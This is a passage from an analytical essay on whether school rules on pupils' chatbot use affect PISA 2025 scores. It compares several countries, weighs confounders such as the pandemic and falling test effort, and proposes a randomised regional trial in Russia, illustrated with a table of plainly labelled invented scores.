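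The Russian rules most resemble the Chinese ones, though Russia's came sixteen months later and rely more on the individual teacher's permission. Both countries keep primary pupils from using AI alone, relax the limits with age, forbid pupils to submit AI-generated work and add lessons about AI. China's results would therefore be the most useful for predicting Russia's, but China is the hardest of the four countries to judge.

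### Scores in PISA 2025

More than 760,000 pupils from 91 countries and economies took part in the 2025 round of PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds (Schleicher, 2026, *Insights and Interpretations*). Russia did not take part, probably because the OECD suspended the country from its bodies in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

For the other countries, the last two PISA rounds allow a comparison between results before and after ChatGPT's release, because nearly all pupils sat the 2022 test before it appeared that November. The table uses scores from the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, with the change since 2022 in brackets.

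| | Science | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang) | 597 | 527 | 612 |
| Estonia | 527 (+1) | 499 (−12) | 508 (−2) |
| South Korea | 526 (−2) | 501 (−15) | 522 (−5) |
| United States | 502 (+2) | 490 (−14) | 463 (−2) |
| OECD average | 482 (−3) | 461 (−14) | 463 (−9) |

Reading scores fell in the United States, as Kravtsov's claim would predict, but they fell by almost the same amount in Estonia, South Korea and across the OECD. American maths scores held up better than the average. The American figures should be treated with some caution because the sample fell short of at least one OECD standard.

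China's high scores are weak evidence for strict rules, because the guidelines were at most about seven months old when the pupils took the test, and Beijing's compulsory lessons started only in September 2025. The four jurisdictions are also among the richest in China and can't represent the whole country. They have no 2022 score, but even their reading score has fallen by 28 points since 2018, when it was 555.

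Estonia's programme can't explain the country's results either, because it started with grades 10 and 11, and most Estonian 15-year-olds are in grade 9. Before the state gave pupils any chatbots, Estonia was already first in Europe in science and mathematics, as its education ministry announced in *PISA 2025* (2026). South Korean pupils had less than a year to use the AI textbooks, and many schools never adopted them.

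PISA will be slow to provide the missing evidence. K-12 Dive, an American education news site, reports that the test has moved from a three-year to a four-year cycle, so the next round is due in 2029.

### Pupils who use AI and pupils who don't

PISA 2025 was the first round of the survey to ask about chatbots in detail. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46 per cent of pupils in OECD countries used them at least weekly to help them learn. Pupils who did not use AI for tasks such as summarising a text, drafting or doing research scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did.

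The OECD equates 20 points with roughly a year of schooling, but its estimates of what a 15-year-old gains in a year range from about 10 points in Serbia to about 25 in the United Kingdom.

The pattern was different for pupils who used AI more generally, "to help me learn". The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* found that, after adjusting for family background, weekly users scored about as well as non-users. Scores were lower both for pupils who used AI almost every day and for those who used it twice a month or less. If the harm to learning rose steadily with AI use, occasional users should have scored higher than weekly users.

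Family wealth doesn't explain why non-users score higher, since pupils who avoid AI tend to come from poorer homes. Ability might explain it if weaker pupils are more likely to use a chatbot. The OECD warns that the pattern may reflect who adopts AI and how they use it. Hong (2026) quotes this warning in Fortune's *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, but opens by saying that the OECD found AI "has led to" lower scores. The Star's headline, *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), is more careful, though many readers will also take it to mean that AI lowers scores.

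None of this evidence tests Kravtsov's distinction between controlled and chaotic use. The OECD compared pupils by how often they used AI and what they used it for, so it counted a pupil who drafts an essay with a teacher's permission the same as one who does it secretly.

The closest measure of teaching about AI is a survey question on whether pupils had to assess the quality of AI-generated information in lessons, and about six in ten had. Among these pupils, frequent users of AI scored slightly higher than the rest, which is encouraging for the ministry's idea of having a class look for a chatbot's mistakes. But on average the OECD found no link between such tasks and science scores after accounting for pupils' and schools' social background. Better-off pupils get these lessons more often, which may explain most of the difference in scores.

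### Countries with much AI use and little

Successful school systems differ widely in how much their pupils use AI. Ponce (2026), in *The top science systems differ unusually widely in student AI use*, found that the share of pupils using AI weekly to learn ranged from 27 to 67 per cent across the 11 systems with the best science scores. Only 0.3 per cent of randomly drawn groups of 11 systems varied as much. Singapore and South Korea are among the heavier users, and Japan and Estonia are among the lighter ones. The Star reports that almost 40 per cent of Japanese pupils never or almost never use AI for schoolwork, compared with 4 per cent in Vietnam.

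Government policy explains some of the differences in how much pupils use AI, but not reliably. Singapore promotes AI tools in schools, and its pupils use them a lot. Taiwan has had a large digital-learning policy since 2021, but its pupils use AI relatively little. *China’s PISA toppers use less AI. Singapore students uses more* (2026) contrasts the two leaders in the rankings and rightly adds that the findings don't show that either approach is better.

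Phone bans are a closer parallel, because many schools changed their phone rules between the two rounds. The share of OECD pupils whose schools ban phones on the premises rose from 34 per cent in 2022 to nearly half in 2025. In schools with bans, 27 per cent of pupils reported distraction in science lessons, compared with 32 per cent in schools with neither a ban nor guidelines for using devices in particular subjects. But countries where bans spread did not improve more than others. Across all countries, the OECD found almost no correlation (0.01) between the change in bans and the change in science scores.

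This suggests that a sensible rule can change behaviour in class without changing national averages within three years. It doesn't prove that AI rules would fail, since a phone ban prevents distraction, while an AI rule is supposed to prevent copying. The OECD also found that countries with more bans tended to have lower scores in 2025, perhaps because struggling systems were quicker to introduce them. AI rules could likewise look harmful even where they help, if governments introduce them because results are falling.

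### Other reasons for falling scores

Scores were falling long before pupils had chatbots. Reading scores in OECD countries peaked in 2012 and science scores in 2009, and maths scores dropped sharply after 2018. Between 2015 and 2025, reading fell by 28 points and maths by 22. About half the reading decline and more than half the maths decline had happened by 2022.

Schleicher stresses that pupils have become worse at evaluating information and combining several sources. According to the OECD, these skills in particular were already declining between 2018 and 2022, so chatbots can't have started the decline, even though it is the one that looks most like their effect. They may have prolonged it since then.

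The pandemic is an obvious possible cause of the fall in scores, but its effect doesn't follow the length of school closures. Sweden kept its schools open in spring 2020, and its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025, while Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and saw no significant change. The share of fourth-graders in OECD countries who were absent at least once every two weeks also rose, from 10.7 per cent in 2019 to 14.8 per cent in 2023. In most countries, pupils reported putting less effort into the 2025 test than earlier groups had reported, so some of the fall may reflect less effort rather than less knowledge.

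AI could still have done harm on top of all this. A drop of 0.1 standard deviations, as in the earlier illustration based on the Turkish trial, would be about 10 points on the PISA scale, close to the actual fall in maths. But the OECD average in science barely moved, even though pupils can copy science homework from a chatbot as easily as any other, which is evidence against a large general effect.

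Changes in scores can also differ between countries by far more than AI rules could plausibly cause. Latvia, Estonia's neighbour, lost 45 points in reading, while Türkiye gained 16. Attributing this gap to AI policy would require showing that Latvia's and Türkiye's rules differed much more than those of Estonia and the United States, whose results moved together. The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* cautions that scores reflect everything pupils have learned up to the age of 15, not a single policy. ChatGPT had been available for only about two and a half years of that time when pupils were tested in spring 2025.

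### A comparison that could test the claim

A better test would compare places that adopt the same rule at different dates. Suppose Russia's education ministry picked half the country's regions at random. From September 2027, teachers in those regions would have to question a few randomly chosen pupils about their homework in every lesson. The other regions would adopt the rule a year later. Pupils in all regions would take the same supervised test each spring. The scores below are invented.

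| | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that start in 2027 | 500 | 497 | −3 |
| Regions that start in 2028 | 490 | 481 | −9 |

In spring 2028 the early regions are 16 points ahead, but they were 10 points ahead before the rule existed. Scores fell by 3 points in the early regions and 9 in the others, perhaps because of absence or better chatbots. The estimated benefit of the rule is the difference between the two changes, −3 − (−9) = 6 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of the regions' different starting levels and any trend they share, both of which distort a comparison of Estonia with the United States.

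The method assumes that without the rule, scores in both groups would have changed by the same amount. Drawing lots makes this likely if there are enough regions. Suppose a region's score typically moves 5 points up or down in a year for reasons unrelated to AI. With one region in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so a gap of 6 could easily be due to chance. With 40 regions in each group, the typical difference drops to about 1.1 points, and a gap of 6 would be convincing. The ministry should also ask pupils anonymously how often they copied, because if the rule had not reduced copying, a rise in scores would need another explanation.

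American states already provide something similar, because a national test of grades 4 and 8 gives results for most states every two years. Tennessee's 2024 law requires districts to have an AI policy, and Ohio gave its districts until July 2026 to adopt one. But neither state requires the same policy in every district, so a researcher would first have to find out what each district's policy requires.

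Russia missed one opportunity to compare regions with and without its guidelines when the ministry sent them to all the regions in the same month. The trial of the new AI course is of limited use as evidence because the schools that joined early may be unusually keen. The state school model offers a better chance of a fair comparison. If the ministry can't supply every school at once in September 2027, it could choose the first schools at random at almost no extra cost.
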